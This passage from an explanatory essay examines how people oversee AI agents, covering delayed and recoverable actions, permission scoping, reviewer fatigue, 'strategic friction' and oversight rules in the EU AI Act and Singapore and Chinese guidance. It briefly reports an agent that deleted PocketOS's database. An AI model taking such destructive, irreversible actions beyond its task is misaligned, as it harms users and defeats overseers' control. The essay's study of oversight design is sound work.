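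As with doorstep sales, the better default depends on which mistake is worse. Keeping an unwanted database for another week uses a little storage, so requiring confirmation before deleting it is reasonable. If an agent never pays an invoice because nobody confirmed the payment, the result may be a late fee, so it may be better to let the payment go through after a day unless someone objects.

Few buyers use their cooling-off rights, and users may cancel few of their agents' pending actions for similar reasons. A pending deletion is also easy to overlook, because the files are still there. With recoverable deletion, the files disappear at once but stay in a bin for a month, so people may notice they are missing while they can still restore them. No study with AI agents appears to have measured how often people cancel actions or restore files in time.

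An agent can draft an email and leave the irreversible step, sending it, to the user. The user can then judge the finished message rather than a description of it, but a user who gets forty drafts a day may start sending them unread.

Limiting an agent's access in advance doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database could not have done so with a token restricted to the job it was doing. But it is hard to know what a job will require. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested models that chose permissions for each task. One model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and another in 11%. Someone then has to grant the missing permission, which brings back some of the approval prompts that the limits were supposed to replace.

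### How to spend human attention

Some actions remain that nobody can undo and that a model can't judge reliably. Turan argues that designers should treat a reviewer's attention as limited and save it for these cases, since each question about a routine command uses attention that the reviewer might need for a later one.

Turan's evidence for this is the simulation, which assumes a rate of fatigue, so it supports the logic of the argument but not any particular number of questions. The argument also requires some agreement on which actions are risky. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement on 125 actions was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe.

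People seem to agree somewhat more, though far from completely. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers judged whether 106 changes proposed by office agents were authorised. Their agreement scored 0.63, and 28 of the changes had no clear majority either way. Many of the tasks contained traps, so disagreement is probably rarer in ordinary work. Still, some of the reviewer errors counted in a test may be reasonable differences of opinion. For those actions it makes sense to ask the user, whose wishes determine what is authorised.

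In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) worry about people who are seldom asked to approve an agent's actions. They argue that overseeing an automated system wears down the skills that oversight requires. A developer who stops writing code gets worse at spotting bad code, and is least prepared when a rare emergency comes. If companies train agents on users' approvals, there may also be a feedback loop, because tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim.

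Their remedy includes "strategic friction", which makes the person think at important moments. The person might record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, choose whether to see the AI's output at all, or answer a prompt about what assumption an approval rests on. The agent might have to wait for explicit verification before a consequential step. They also want employers to enforce breaks, rotate reviewers, have people regularly work without AI, and plant known errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention.

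One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary, but point out that no interface can relieve the exhaustion of a long session.

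The case for strategic friction relies mostly on research about other kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues didn't test their package on people who supervise agents. The students who had to give reasons for accepting AI suggestions accepted fewer flawed ones, which is encouraging. But users who find the friction annoying can turn it off, as many have done with ordinary prompts, so it may work best where an employer can require it.

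Like Turan, Mitchell and colleagues want automated checks and clear limits on what needs approval, so that people can save their judgment for decisions that require it. They differ from Turan mainly in asking people to do more work on each remaining decision and to keep practising between decisions.

Anthropic's advice fits this division of labour. In March it wrote that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression", and in August it still told users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The people who most need to do these reviews may be out of practice if auto mode handles everything else.

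### What the law and official guidance require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. The people overseeing such a system must be able to monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to stop the system and to disregard, override or reverse its output. The article usually doesn't apply to ordinary coding assistants.

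These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament adopted changes to the Act in June 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the new date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, is December 2, 2027. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) criticises the changes for doing little more than delaying the deadlines.

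An automated reviewer can't satisfy Article 14 alone, because the overseers must be human. But the article doesn't require a person to approve every action. A recruitment agent with an automated reviewer could plausibly comply if a trained person could follow its work, stop it and reverse its decisions. Snapshots and delayed execution would help, since a person has little chance of stopping an action that takes two seconds. A company that relied on approval prompts its staff couldn't understand might not comply, even if a person approved every action.

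Singapore's voluntary guidance on agents is more specific about approval. It calls for organisations to define checkpoints that require a human decision, and the reasons it lists for a checkpoint are high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. A system that let a model alone approve irreversible actions would not meet this guidance, but a company could follow it and use an automated reviewer for everything else. China's framework calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in highly autonomous systems, which are for stopping an agent rather than approving its actions.

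None of these texts sets a minimum catch rate for the human overseer. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such frameworks also barely address whether people can realistically do what the rules expect at each decision. A company could therefore document thousands of human approvals without knowing whether they prevented any harm.
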